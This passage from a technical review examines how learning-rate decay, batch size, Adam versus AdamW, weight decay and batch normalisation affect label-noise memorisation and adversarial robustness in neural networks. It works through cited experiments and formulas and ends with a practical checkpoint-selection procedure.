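| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The first cut in the learning rate therefore lowered the error briefly before the error rose again. Rice and colleagues tried smoother schedules on CIFAR-10, but these only made the rise more gradual, and none reached an error as low as the minimum after a single sharp cut. Larger networks were more robust overall but still overfitted.

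In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate at different epochs. Robust overfitting began when they cut the rate, whichever epoch they chose. It didn't appear when they kept the rate at 0.1, even in a very long run. They also varied the cut at epoch 100 from none to a factor of 20, and larger cuts produced more overfitting.

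Someone tracking only ordinary test accuracy would have missed the loss of robustness. In the standard adversarial training runs, accuracy on unaltered test images rose from 81.6% at the most robust checkpoint to 84.7% at the end of training, while accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 52.5% to 46.2%.

### How decay might cause it

In Wang and colleagues' explanation, an attack adds faint features typical of cats to a training image of a dog, and the network classifies it as a cat. At a high learning rate, the network can't learn to classify many such images correctly. After the rate is lowered, it can, but only by associating those faint cat features with the label "dog". An attacker can then make the network classify a test image of a cat as a dog by strengthening features that cats already have.

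Several of their experiments support this. In one, they collected attacked training images that had fooled the network at epoch 60 and showed them to later versions of it. Without learning rate decay, the later network classified fewer than 25% of them correctly. With decay, it classified most of them correctly, but this didn't make it more robust on test images.

They also added faint, class-typical changes of up to 4/255 per pixel to the training images and continued adversarial training for ten epochs. After learning rate decay, stronger changes caused larger losses in test robustness, but the losses were much smaller without the decay.

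The most specific evidence concerns pairs of classes. If the explanation is right, the network's mistakes before decay should predict the reverse mistakes under attack afterwards. For example, if it often mistook training images of dogs for cats before decay, then attacked test images of cats should often be mistaken for dogs after it. Wang and colleagues found this reversed pattern, and it grew stronger after decay. Without decay, the two kinds of mistake were almost uncorrelated. A general loss of robustness would not obviously produce such a pattern.

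The evidence that the attacks contain features of the wrong class is weaker. Wang and colleagues gave the attacked training images the labels that the network had wrongly predicted for them, then continued ordinary training on these images and reached more than 55% accuracy on unaltered test images. With random labels, accuracy fell to about 10%. But Wallace showed that a network's mistakes can carry information even when the images have not been attacked. Training on the original images with the same wrong labels would have measured how much of the 55% came from the attack.

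### Are hard-to-fit patterns non-robust features?

Wang and colleagues explain this effect of learning rate decay with Li, Wei and Ma's theory that a small learning rate favours patterns that are hard to fit. They say these patterns correspond to non-robust features, but they cite earlier work for this and don't test it.

A feature can be both hard to fit and fragile. In Li, Wei and Ma's artificial data, the nonlinear pattern's vectors are separated by a tiny gap, so an attacker who can move an input across it can reverse the label. But fragile features aren't always hard to fit. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial data, a linear classifier can learn the fragile average.

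The networks also differ in what they learn. Li, Wei and Ma's hard-to-fit pattern predicts the correct label wherever it appears. After the learning rate is lowered, Wang and colleagues' network connects cat features with the label "dog", an association that is false on new images. Even though every label is correct, that is closer to memorising label noise than to learning a useful feature.

Robust overfitting is therefore good evidence that lowering the learning rate lets an adversarially trained network fit its training attacks in a way that makes it less robust on new images, but it is not evidence that lowering the rate makes an ordinary network rely more on useful non-robust features. Testing that would require the relabel-and-retrain test on ordinarily trained networks from before and after a cut, with runs of equal length at the original rate as controls.

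Wang and colleagues' remedy combines a smaller cut in the learning rate with a penalty when the network's predictions differ from those made using a running average of its earlier weights. They tested it with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks than PGD alone. Accuracy stayed at about 51% with their method, while under standard adversarial training it fell from 47.5% at the best checkpoint to 42.3% at the end. Because their method changes two things, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the smaller cut.

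### Decay in language-model training

Developers usually lower the learning rate while pretraining a language model, then fine-tune the model. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied how lowering the learning rate affects fine-tuning. They measured sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves around the current weights. For large models, they estimated it from how much the predictions change when they add small random numbers to the weights.

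Sharpness rose during pretraining in all five models measured this way. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, trained at a constant learning rate for a long time before decay. Their sharpness stayed flat during that period and rose quickly once the rate fell, as expected from the stability argument.

Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and measured how much general ability each one lost. At high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints lost more, and for SmolLM3 the drop in ability grew sharply at the point where the pretraining learning rate began to fall. In a separate experiment on four models with about 1 billion weights each, lower fine-tuning learning rates preserved more of the original abilities at equal training loss.

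The results suggest that learning-rate decay also moves language models into steeper regions, where memorisation may be easier. But Rofin and colleagues didn't measure wrong labels or non-robust features, or report how well the models performed on new examples of the fine-tuning task. They also acknowledge that their evidence for the effect of decay during pretraining is correlational.

### A stopping procedure

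To choose a stopping point fairly, an engineer needs a validation set separate from the test set. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and chose the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. Its robust test error was 46.9%, only 0.2 percentage points higher than that of the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

The following procedure uses the same idea for ordinary training:

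1. Before training, set aside a validation set and leave the test set untouched. Inject known wrong labels into the remaining training data only.
2. Choose the selection measure in advance. Use validation accuracy if only ordinary performance matters, and include accuracy under a fixed attack if robustness matters too.
3. Train at the high rate until validation accuracy and A, the accuracy on correctly labelled training examples, stop improving. Save a checkpoint.
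4. Continue from that checkpoint in two runs, one with a lower rate and one at the original rate. The second run shows which changes would have happened without decay.
5. Save a checkpoint after every epoch and record the selection measure, A, M and R. Continue for long enough to see whether an early gain lasts.
6. Select the checkpoint that does best on the chosen measure, and evaluate it once on the test set.

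The four records also help to explain what decay has done:

| After the cut | Likely explanation | Checkpoint to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy rises and M stays low | The network is learning useful patterns that need smaller steps | A late one |
| Validation accuracy rises, then falls as M climbs | Memorised noise is starting to reduce accuracy | The one at the peak |
| Validation accuracy holds steady as M climbs | The network is memorising noise without a visible loss of accuracy | The most robust of those with similar accuracy |
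| Validation accuracy rises but accuracy under attack falls | The network is becoming more brittle, whatever the cause | One chosen by accuracy under attack, if robustness matters |

The validation set must be large enough to detect the differences being compared. With 1,000 images and an error rate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. That is small enough to detect the 8-point rise in Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, but not a benefit of 0.4 points like those on Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's map. With 5,000 images, the number Liu and colleagues held out from CIFAR-10, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points.

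Wrong labels in the validation set matter less if they are random. If 20% of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong and spread evenly over the other nine classes, a true gain of 1 point is measured as about 0.8 points, so the ranking of checkpoints should stay roughly the same. Systematic errors are more serious, because a network that has learned the annotators' mistakes will score higher for repeating them. In that case, having people check the validation labels is worthwhile, even if checking the whole training set would cost too much.

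## Choosing the batch size and the optimiser

For plain SGD, gradient noise depends roughly on the ratio η/B of learning rate to batch size, so an engineer who changes one must decide whether to adjust the other.

### Changing the batch size and learning rate together

Suppose a run on 50,000 images uses a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, and the engineer wants larger batches.

| Batch size | Learning rate | η/B | Steps per epoch | Learning rate × steps per epoch | Curvature limit, 2/η |
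|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 391 | 39 | 20 |
| 512 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 98 | 10 | 20 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.0008 | 98 | 39 | 5 |
| 8,192 | 6.4 | 0.0008 | 6 | 39 | 0.3 |

Raising only the batch size to 512 cuts both the noise and the distance the weights can travel in an epoch to a quarter, so any change in memorisation could come from less noise or from less training. Raising the learning rate to 0.4 as well restores the noise and the distance to their original values.

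*Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* tested this rule on CIFAR-10 with VGG11, an image network, and found that a learning rate of 0.001 with a batch size of 128 gave almost the same learning curve per epoch as 0.005 with 640. Scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size matched the curves less well. The rule also held for schedules. Test accuracy was 90.23% when the learning rate cycled between a low and a high value, 90.24% when the batch size cycled instead, and 88.17% when both stayed constant. Raising the batch size late in training may therefore act like learning-rate decay, which can trigger memorisation.

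The last column of the table shows one reason the rule eventually fails. The highest curvature at which the network can settle depends only on the learning rate, so training would probably diverge at a rate of 6.4. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the curves separated once the common multiplier became too large, and the mismatch was worse with a smaller training set.

The ratio also misstates the noise when a batch contains much of the training set. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the noise scale as

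η·(N/B − 1),

where N is the number of training examples. This is close to η·N/B for small batches but falls to zero when the batch is the whole training set. They also found that, at a fixed learning rate, test accuracy peaks at a batch size proportional to η·N, so a batch can be too small as well as too large.

Momentum also affects how much error noisy labels cause. In the theoretical model in *Momentum in large-batch training* (2026), this error is proportional to η/(B·(1 − β)), where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and β is the share of the previous step that carries over into the next. By that formula, a learning rate of 0.01 with β = 0.9 gives the same error as 0.1 without momentum at the same batch size. For Adam, the square-root rule is the better starting point, so the learning rate doubles when the batch size quadruples.

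### Does less gradient noise mean more memorisation?

More noise in SGD's updates can improve a network's accuracy on new data even when the network memorises nearly every wrong label. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* describes a small network trained on MNIST for 1,000 epochs with random labels on 25% or 50% of the images. Batch sizes ranged from 25 to 1,000 and learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1. Among the runs that fitted at least 99.9% of the random labels, those with a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) had better validation accuracy, whether the extra noise came from a smaller batch or a larger learning rate.

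Training with large batches also takes fewer steps per epoch, which makes many comparisons unfair. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* controlled for this by giving small and large batches the same number of steps. Very large batches still did worse on the test set, even when they reached a lower training loss, so a shortage of steps can't be the whole explanation.

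### Why large batches can make Adam fit noise

In *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that batch size can decide what a network trained with Adam learns. As in Han and colleagues' model, each artificial image has a signal patch and a noise patch. The signal patch is y·v, where the label y is +1 or −1 and v is a vector with a single non-zero entry. The noise patch has random values at s randomly chosen positions, which almost never overlap between images. It also contains −α·y·v, a weak copy of the signal with its sign reversed.

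All the labels are correct, and "noise" here means the random patch. A network that fits the patch has therefore memorised individual images rather than label noise.

The network is a two-layer convolutional network whose neurons each apply the same weights to both patches. If the weighted sum z is positive, the neuron outputs z to the power q, where q is at least 3. Otherwise it outputs zero.

Tang and colleagues proved two results for Adam and for AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. When the batch is a fixed fraction of the training set, the network fits every training image but does no better than guessing on new ones. With small enough batches and suitable weight decay, the network still fits every training image, but its test error approaches zero. For AdamW, "small enough" means the batch size grows more slowly than the square root of the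 number of training examples.

The cause is the way Adam sets its step sizes. For each weight w with gradient g, it keeps two running averages:

new m = β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

new v = β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

new w = w − η·m / √(v + ε).

In these formulas, v is the average squared gradient, not the signal vector, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient g stays the same for a while, m approaches g and √v approaches |g|, so the weight moves by about η per step, however small the gradient is.

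In plain gradient descent, the signal has a large advantage because every image contributes to its gradient, whereas each noise position gets a gradient from just one image. Adam removes that advantage. In Tang and colleagues' synthetic experiment, each noise patch has 100 random values with a standard deviation of 0.1. One large-batch step moves the signal weight by η, which changes a neuron's response to the signal by η. The same step moves all 100 noise weights by η in the helpful direction, which changes the response to that noise patch by about

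100 × 0.1 × 0.8 × η = 8η,

where 0.8 is the average size of a normally distributed value with standard deviation 1. The network therefore fits the noise about eight times as fast as the signal.

Fitting the noise then changes the sign of the signal weight, so the network misclassifies new images. Neurons that respond strongly to the noise patches also receive a gradient from the reversed signal in those patches. With q = 3, a neuron's gradient grows with the square of its response, so a response eight times as large gives a gradient 64 times as large. The reversed signal has a strength of 0.2, which makes its gradient about 13 times the gradient from the true signal.

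Small batches interrupt this sequence. With 200 training images and a batch size of 2, the signal appears at every step, but a given noise patch appears only once in 100 steps. In between, Adam's average m shrinks to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of its earlier value, and weight decay pulls the noise weights back towards zero. With a batch size of 100, the same patch returns every second step on average, before its contribution to m has decayed much.

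The synthetic experiment ran for 10,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005.

| Optimiser | Weight decay λ | Batch size | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.00001 | 100 | 0% | 95.45% |
| Adam | 0.00001 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| AdamW | 0.01 | 100 | 0% | 54.85% |
| AdamW | 0.01 | 2 | 0% | 0% |

The small-batch runs took 50 times as many steps as the large-batch runs, but the large-batch runs had still fitted every training image, so they weren't simply undertrained. Adam's error of 95% is far worse than guessing, as expected if the signal weight had changed sign.

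Adding randomness to the labels may also help. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) studies a similar model with signal and noise patches. In that model, randomly flipping labels during training stops noise memorisation from growing while the network keeps learning the signal.

### The CIFAR-10 results

Tang and colleagues also trained VGG16 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, using batch sizes from 16 to 8,192. For each batch size, they took the best result from learning rates of 0.0005, 0.0001 and 0.00001. Test error rose with batch size for both networks and both optimisers, and rose sharply above a certain point. The trend held across five random seeds and nine momentum settings. It also held for a ResNet-50 trained on 100,000 ImageNet photographs.

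These results fit the theory but don't confirm its mechanism. Every CIFAR-10 run lasted 100 epochs, which is about 312,500 steps with a batch size of 16 but only 700 with 8,192. The square-root rule would also raise the learning rate about 23-fold between those batch sizes, but the highest rate available was the same for both. Some large-batch networks may therefore have learned too little overall. Test error alone can't distinguish this from fitting noise, and photographs have no labelled noise patch to check. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some modern image networks do well with large batches, contrary to their theory.

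Batch normalisation also complicates comparisons between batch sizes, because changing the batch size changes what the normalisation layers compute during training. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) reports that networks with batch normalisation memorised more corrupted labels than networks without it, across several batch sizes and optimisers. A comparison of batch sizes should therefore use the same normalisation layers throughout, and ideally include a network without any.

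### Why Adam tolerates less weight decay than AdamW

Plain SGD gives the same result whether weight decay is part of the gradient or a separate term, but Adam does not. Adam adds λ·w to the gradient before dividing by √v, so if λ·w is larger than the gradient from the data, almost the whole step shrinks the weight. AdamW leaves λ·w out of the running averages and subtracts η·λ·w separately.

The problem is worst at the start of training. If the starting weights have a typical size σ₀, the data gradient in Tang and colleagues' network is roughly σ₀ to the power q − 1, and the decay term is λ·σ₀. Decay therefore wins when

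λ > σ₀^(q − 2),

ignoring constants, and the network never gets away from its starting point. With σ₀ = 0.01 and q = 3, the limit is about 0.01. In the synthetic experiment, Adam failed to train at λ = 0.05.

AdamW does not have this problem, and it trained successfully at this setting. With a weight of 0.01 and λ = 0.5, decay moves the weight by 0.005η per step, while the data can move it by about η. The theory requires fairly strong decay for AdamW, at least about min(B²/N, 1), because weaker decay might not remove the noise.

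On CIFAR-10, with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.0001, Adam's test error rose sharply when the regularisation strength λ exceeded 0.05, while AdamW remained stable up to 0.5. Tang and colleagues tested Adam at only one value above 0.05, which was 0.1, and didn't test AdamW above 0.5, so AdamW's limit may be higher. λ has a different effect in each optimiser, so these results don't show that AdamW can withstand ten times as much regularisation. Tang and colleagues scaled AdamW's values by 1/25 to make the comparison fairer. An engineer who switches from Adam to AdamW should therefore tune λ again.

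### When larger batches help with wrong labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion about batch size in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They compared batch sizes from 32 to 256 on MNIST and found that larger batches gave better test accuracy. In a separate experiment, they kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added many copies with random labels. Even with 100 random labels for every correct one, a convolutional network reached 91% test accuracy on MNIST.

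Suppose there are 20 random labels for each correct one. Among the 21 copies of an image of a 3, on average three have the label "3", one by design and two by chance, and two have each of the other labels. The network has to learn from that difference of one in 21. The correct label outnumbers each wrong label by about 1.5 examples on average in a batch of 32, and by about 12 in a batch of 256. This margin grows eightfold, but the random variation in the counts grows only by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, so the gradients from the wrong labels largely cancel while those from the correct labels add up.

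Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss, and accuracy then didn't fall as label noise increased. They also found that the best learning rate on CIFAR-10 was lower with more label noise. Larger batches and lower learning rates both reduce gradient noise. Tanaka and colleagues instead chose higher learning rates for noisier data, though their method also corrected the labels during training.

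The noise rate explains part of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues' data contain no wrong labels, so a larger batch has no wrong gradients to average out. With 10% wrong labels, a batch of 32 already has about 29 correct labels, so a larger batch can add little. Averaging matters most when correct labels barely outnumber each kind of wrong label.

The effect of batch size probably also depends on when training stops. Rolnick and colleagues measured how well their networks learned the shared pattern. Those networks couldn't memorise most of the wrong labels, because the same image appeared with many conflicting labels and a network gives only one answer per image. Tang and colleagues trained until the network had fitted every image. In the MNIST runs with 25% or 50% random labels, where networks did memorise the labels, smaller batches gave better results.

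Two findings count against a simple answer based on memorisation. Rolnick and colleagues made memorisation possible by using different images for the random labels, and test accuracy was essentially the same. They didn't report how many wrong labels the network had fitted, so training may have ended before memorisation began. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's cat-and-dog experiments, a ResNet memorised all the random labels at every batch size from 128 to 1,024, yet test accuracy stayed close to its best. The same happened at a batch size of 128 with up to 80% random labels.

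No experiment here varies batch size, noise rate and stopping point together. A useful one would train with small and large batches on data with 10% and 80% wrong labels, then compare test accuracy and M at the best checkpoint and after full memorisation. Until someone runs it, larger batches are worth trying when most labels are wrong and training will stop early, but Rolnick and colleagues' results don't justify them for training that will continue until the network fits every label.

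### Full-batch training can fit wrong labels first

Averaging over the whole training set doesn't always favour correct labels. The main evidence is the May 2026 study *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, in which full-batch training fitted wrong answers first. Its two-layer networks were trained on modular addition, which here means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113. The training set was half of the 12,769 possible sums, some with wrong answers. The wrong answers were fitted first with Adam, AdamW, SGD and Muon, a newer optimiser, and their lead over correct answers was larger when fewer answers were wrong.

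Their explanation compares how quickly the loss falls per example. Let G_c be the sum of the gradients from the correctly labelled examples and G_n the sum from the mislabelled ones. A small step along the combined gradient lowers the loss per example at rates proportional to

s_c = G_c·(G_c + G_n) / number of correct examples

s_n = G_n·(G_c + G_n) / number of wrong examples.

Suppose 5 of 100 labels are wrong, the squared lengths of G_c and G_n are 100 and 20, and their dot product is −10 because they partly conflict. Then s_c is 90/95, or about 0.9, and s_n is 10/5, or 2. The correctly labelled examples have more influence in total, but the model's fit to each mislabelled example improves about twice as fast.

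With small batches, the wrong examples change from step to step, so a step that helps the network fit one set may not help it fit the next. The researchers suggest that this weakens or removes the effect.

The table gives the figures for their MNIST network, trained with AdamW. The last column shows the share of wrong labels the network would match by chance if its errors were spread evenly across the nine wrong classes.

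| Wrong labels | Epoch | Accuracy on correct labels | Wrong labels matched | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.8% |

The matches are almost exactly what chance would produce. After one epoch, which is a single step in full-batch training, the network misclassified nearly every image, so it matched many wrong labels by accident. The chance correction that Baygorrea and Gomes define for M would reduce these scores to about zero. The MNIST check is therefore no evidence that the network memorised wrong labels first.

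The arithmetic result is more secure, because with 113 possible answers, chance errors would match less than 1% of the wrong labels. But the task is unusual in that the networks fitted the whole training set long before they could solve new sums. At first, they were probably memorising the correct answers one by one as well, so neither kind of label had the advantage of a shared pattern.

The usual order, in which a network learns real patterns before it fits wrong labels, therefore depends on the network finding the pattern quickly. Image classifiers often find it quickly, as in Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs with a batch size of 256. When a task's rule is slow to learn, an engineer should check A, R and chance-corrected M from the first few steps before relying on early stopping or using early losses to find wrong labels.

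## Using weight decay and other regularisation

Early stopping works only if the network learns the pattern before it memorises the wrong labels. Weight decay acts throughout training by penalising memorisation more than learning a shared pattern.

### Why memorising a label takes larger weights

Suppose a linear classifier has N = 1,000 training examples, 10% of them mislabelled. Each input has one shared measurement, which equals the true label (+1 or −1), and one private measurement, which is 1 for that example and 0 for all others. The classifier can learn the pattern with the shared weight u, or memorise each label with that example's private weight.

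A shared weight of 1 gives the true label for every example. To reverse that answer for one mislabelled example, its private weight has to contribute 2 in the opposite direction, which adds 4 to the sum of squared weights. Memorising all 100 wrong labels therefore adds 400 to the sum, while the shared weight, which fits the other 900 labels, adds only 1.

Gradient descent with weight decay minimises the average loss plus λ/2 times the sum of squared weights. If the loss is half the squared error and p is the share of wrong labels, the best solution is

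u = (1 − 2p) / (1 + λ + 1/N)

output on a mislabelled example = u − (1 + u) / (1 + N·λ),

where a positive output means the true class and a negative one means the wrong given label.

| Weight decay λ | Output on a new example | Output on a mislabelled training example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.80 | −0.84 |
| 0.001 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

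Memorisation stops when the weight decay λ exceeds about 1/(N·u), which is 0.00125 here. Increasing λ to that point hardly changes the shared weight. Decay suppresses the private weights first because only one example contributes to the gradient of each, while all 1,000 contribute to the gradient of the shared weight.

Too much decay removes the pattern as well. The linear classifier still gets the sign right at λ = 10, but a network, which passes the pattern through several layers, can lose it at a much smaller λ. If u is the product of two weights, its best value is about 0.8 − λ, which reaches zero at λ = 0.8.

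The safe range also depends on the data. If each private measurement is 10 instead of 1, the network can memorise the labels with much smaller private weights, and the threshold rises from 0.00125 to about 0.16. Images have thousands of pixel values, which together can make a single image easy to distinguish from the others. If 40% of the labels are wrong instead of 10%, the threshold is four times as high.

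The weight decay penalty does not favour robust features over non-robust ones. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial data, the classifier can produce an output of 1 by giving the strong measurement a weight of 1, or by giving each of the 10,000 weak measurements a weight of 1/300. The squared weights add up to 1 in the first case and about 0.11 in the second, so weight decay favours using the weak measurements, even though their average is fragile.

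### Experiments with dropout and weight decay

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with random labels on 20% to 80% of the images. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, so the network learned shared patterns first. As it then memorised the random labels, many more validation images ended up so close to a decision boundary that a change of 0.3/255 per pixel altered the prediction.

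They then compared regularisers by training two networks for each setting, one on the true labels and one on completely random labels. A good regulariser would lower training accuracy on the random labels without lowering validation accuracy on the true ones. They tried weight decay from 0 to 1, dropout rates up to 0.9, and random noise in the inputs or hidden layers. Dropout worked best, especially when combined with adversarial training.

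Arpit and colleagues conclude only that regularisers slow memorisation, not that they prevent it. They also trained separate networks on true and random labels, so their comparison doesn't show whether one network trained on a mixture of both would ignore the wrong labels.

In *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020) changed 80% of the MNIST labels to random wrong ones and trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons. A network that had learned only to recognise digits would match 20% of the given labels. With either dropout or weight decay, at strengths chosen by validation performance, training accuracy quickly passed 20% and the network did poorly on clean validation images.

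They also calculated that a network must get at least 80% of the training labels wrong if its weights contain no information about this label noise. If the weights contain one bit of it per example, the minimum falls to 40.5%. The noise amounts to about 3.3 bits per example, so storing less than a third of it could be enough to match almost 60% of the labels.

Harutyunyan and colleagues' method, like early-learning regularisation, doesn't rely on the size of the weights. A second network receives the image but not its label and predicts the gradient, and the classifier trains only on these predictions. With 80% wrong labels on MNIST, this raised a convolutional network's test accuracy from 87.2% to 97.7%. The second network learns from real gradients, which depend on the labels, so it can memorise noise too. To prevent this, the researchers had to penalise large predicted gradients.

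### A network that unlearns wrong labels

The strongest evidence for weight decay comes from arithmetic tasks. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported grokking, or delayed generalisation, on small arithmetic datasets. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) added wrong labels to such a task. A two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons learned addition modulo 97 from half of the 9,409 possible sums, with random answers for 35% of them. It trained for 2,000 full-batch steps, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.01.

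| Weight decay λ | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new sums | Wrong answers in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Memorised |
| 5 | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% | Partly memorised |
| 15 | About 65% | 100% | Ignored |
| 20 | Chance | Chance | Ignored, but the rule is lost too |

At λ = 15, the network gave the correct sum even for the training examples labelled with wrong answers. At λ = 20, it reached the same state, but its weights then shrank almost to zero.

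Doshi and colleagues also identified which neurons computed the rule and which memorised the wrong answers. In neurons that compute the rule, the weights rise and fall in a regular wave across the 97 numbers. Without weight decay, the network also had neurons with no such pattern. Removing these irregular neurons made the network reproduce fewer of the wrong answers it was trained on but didn't lower its accuracy on new sums, while removing the regular ones did the opposite. At λ = 15, almost no irregular neurons remained, so weight decay had removed the memorisation instead of hiding it.

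Dropout had a similar effect in this network. The rule needs only 49 wave frequencies, so the 500 neurons include about ten for each, and losing a few does little harm. Memorised answers lack this redundancy. In transformers and three-layer networks, however, dropout mostly stopped the network from fitting the data at all, and only weight decay made it ignore every wrong answer.

### Why the results disagree

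The choice of task can't fully explain the disagreement. Doshi and colleagues also trained a four-layer fully connected network on MNIST with wrong labels, a setting close to the one where Harutyunyan and colleagues saw memorisation. Strong enough weight decay kept the network from memorising the wrong labels, while more dropout lowered both training and test accuracy.

Decay strength varies enormously. With λ = 15 and a learning rate of 0.01, each AdamW step shrinks the weights by 15%, which is 3,000 times as much as at a common SGD setting (λ = 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1). The strongest decay that Arpit and colleagues tried shrinks them by 1% per step at their initial learning rate. Harutyunyan and colleagues chose the strength by validation accuracy, which may favour weak decay because a network can reach its best accuracy early, before it has memorised much.

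The effect of weight decay also depends on training time. In the arithmetic runs with strong decay, the network first fitted the wrong answers and later unlearned them, and training accuracy dropped suddenly from 100% to about 65%. Stopping before the drop would have made weight decay look ineffective. With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, a weight with no gradient to maintain it shrinks to 37% of its size after about 1/(η·λ) steps. That is about 7 steps in the arithmetic runs at λ = 15 and 20,000 steps at the common SGD setting.

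Arithmetic is also an unusually favourable case for weight decay, because one exact rule explains every correct label. No such rule exists for photographs, so a network may have to memorise the labels of unusual but correctly labelled ones, and decay strong enough to erase memorised wrong labels will probably erase some of those correct labels too. The loss function also matters. The main arithmetic runs used squared error, but with cross-entropy, Doshi and colleagues found that only a narrow range of decay strengths worked.

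Weight decay can prevent memorisation, but the evidence for this comes from simple tasks and often from very strong decay. At ordinary strengths, it probably only slows memorisation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, networks still fitted random labels with weight decay on.

### How weight decay interacts with the learning rate

Weight decay can improve test accuracy even when it doesn't stop a network from fitting its training set. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko et al., 2023) trained a ResNet18 for 5 million steps on datasets of different sizes. On the small datasets, the networks trained with weight decay reached zero training error but had lower test error than those trained without it.

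Smaller final weights don't explain the benefit. D'Angelo and colleagues also trained networks from different starting learning rates, and lowered every rate to 0.001 after 250 epochs. Runs with the same λ ended with the same total weight size and training loss, but those that started at a large rate had lower test error.

Their explanation involves gradient noise. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by making all its weights larger. The gradients then fade, and the gradient noise fades with them. Weight decay stops this growth and so keeps the noise alive. They conjecture that, on average, SGD then behaves as if it were minimising

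loss + (λ/2)·|w|² + η·σ²·|J|²,

where σ is the scale of the noise and |J| measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, σ rose and |J| fell as the product η·λ increased. Test error was lowest at an intermediate value of the product, so the best weight decay depends on the learning rate.

Weight decay can be useful as an explicit regulariser when some labels are wrong, although D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that it is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". The arithmetic network trained on its full dataset at every step, so there was no gradient noise, and weight decay still removed the memorised answers.

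### Effective learning rate in networks with normalisation

A normalisation layer rescales its inputs to a standard average and spread. If all the weights feeding into it double, its output stays the same, so weight decay can't simplify what the layer computes by shrinking those weights. It does change how quickly training changes them.

Only the direction of these weights matters, so the gradient g is always at right angles to the weight vector w. Each SGD step therefore makes w longer, adding η²·|g|² to its squared length, while decay removes about 2·η·λ·|w|². The two effects balance when

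η·|g| / |w| = √(2·η·λ).

The left side is the angle, in radians, that the weights turn in one step, and it acts as the layer's effective learning rate. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) gives this angle as √(2·η·λ/(1 + α)) for SGD with momentum α. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and α = 0.9, the weights turn by about 0.4 degrees per step. Quadrupling either η or λ doubles the angle.

According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), weight decay brings all normalised layers towards the same ratio of gradient size to weight size, so they learn at similar speeds. This balance partly explains why AdamW outperforms Adam with an ordinary weight penalty.

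In a ResNet, raising λ may limit memorisation for the same reason as raising the learning rate, and the protection may be just as temporary. If η drops tenfold, the angle by which each step rotates the weights immediately drops tenfold too. It then slowly recovers towards a value about three times smaller than the original, but at the lower learning rate this can take longer than the rest of the run. The output layer usually has no normalisation after it, so weight decay still directly penalises large weights there.

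### Batch normalisation can increase memorisation

Batch normalisation has some regularising effect. In the two-layer arithmetic network, it helped by giving low weight to the neurons that memorised answers and high weight to those that computed the rule. But Doshi and colleagues found that a three-layer network with batch normalisation still memorised the wrong answers.

In image classifiers, batch normalisation had a harmful effect. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* reported in May 2026 that it increased memorisation in five network designs and on four datasets, with 5% to 30% of the labels flipped. The increase persisted in comparisons at equal numbers of training steps and equal test loss. The networks trained for 200 epochs with Adam, without dropout or data augmentation.

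The paper's explanation starts from the layer's formula:

output = γ·(h − μ)/σ + β,

where h is the input, μ and σ are its average and standard deviation over the batch, and γ and β are learned. An unusual or mislabelled example can lie far from the average. Until the network fits that example, its gradient tends to push γ up, while the ordinary examples mostly determine σ. The ratio γ/σ therefore grows, and a larger ratio makes the example easier to memorise. For an example t standard deviations from the average in a batch of size B, each step raises the output for the given label by about

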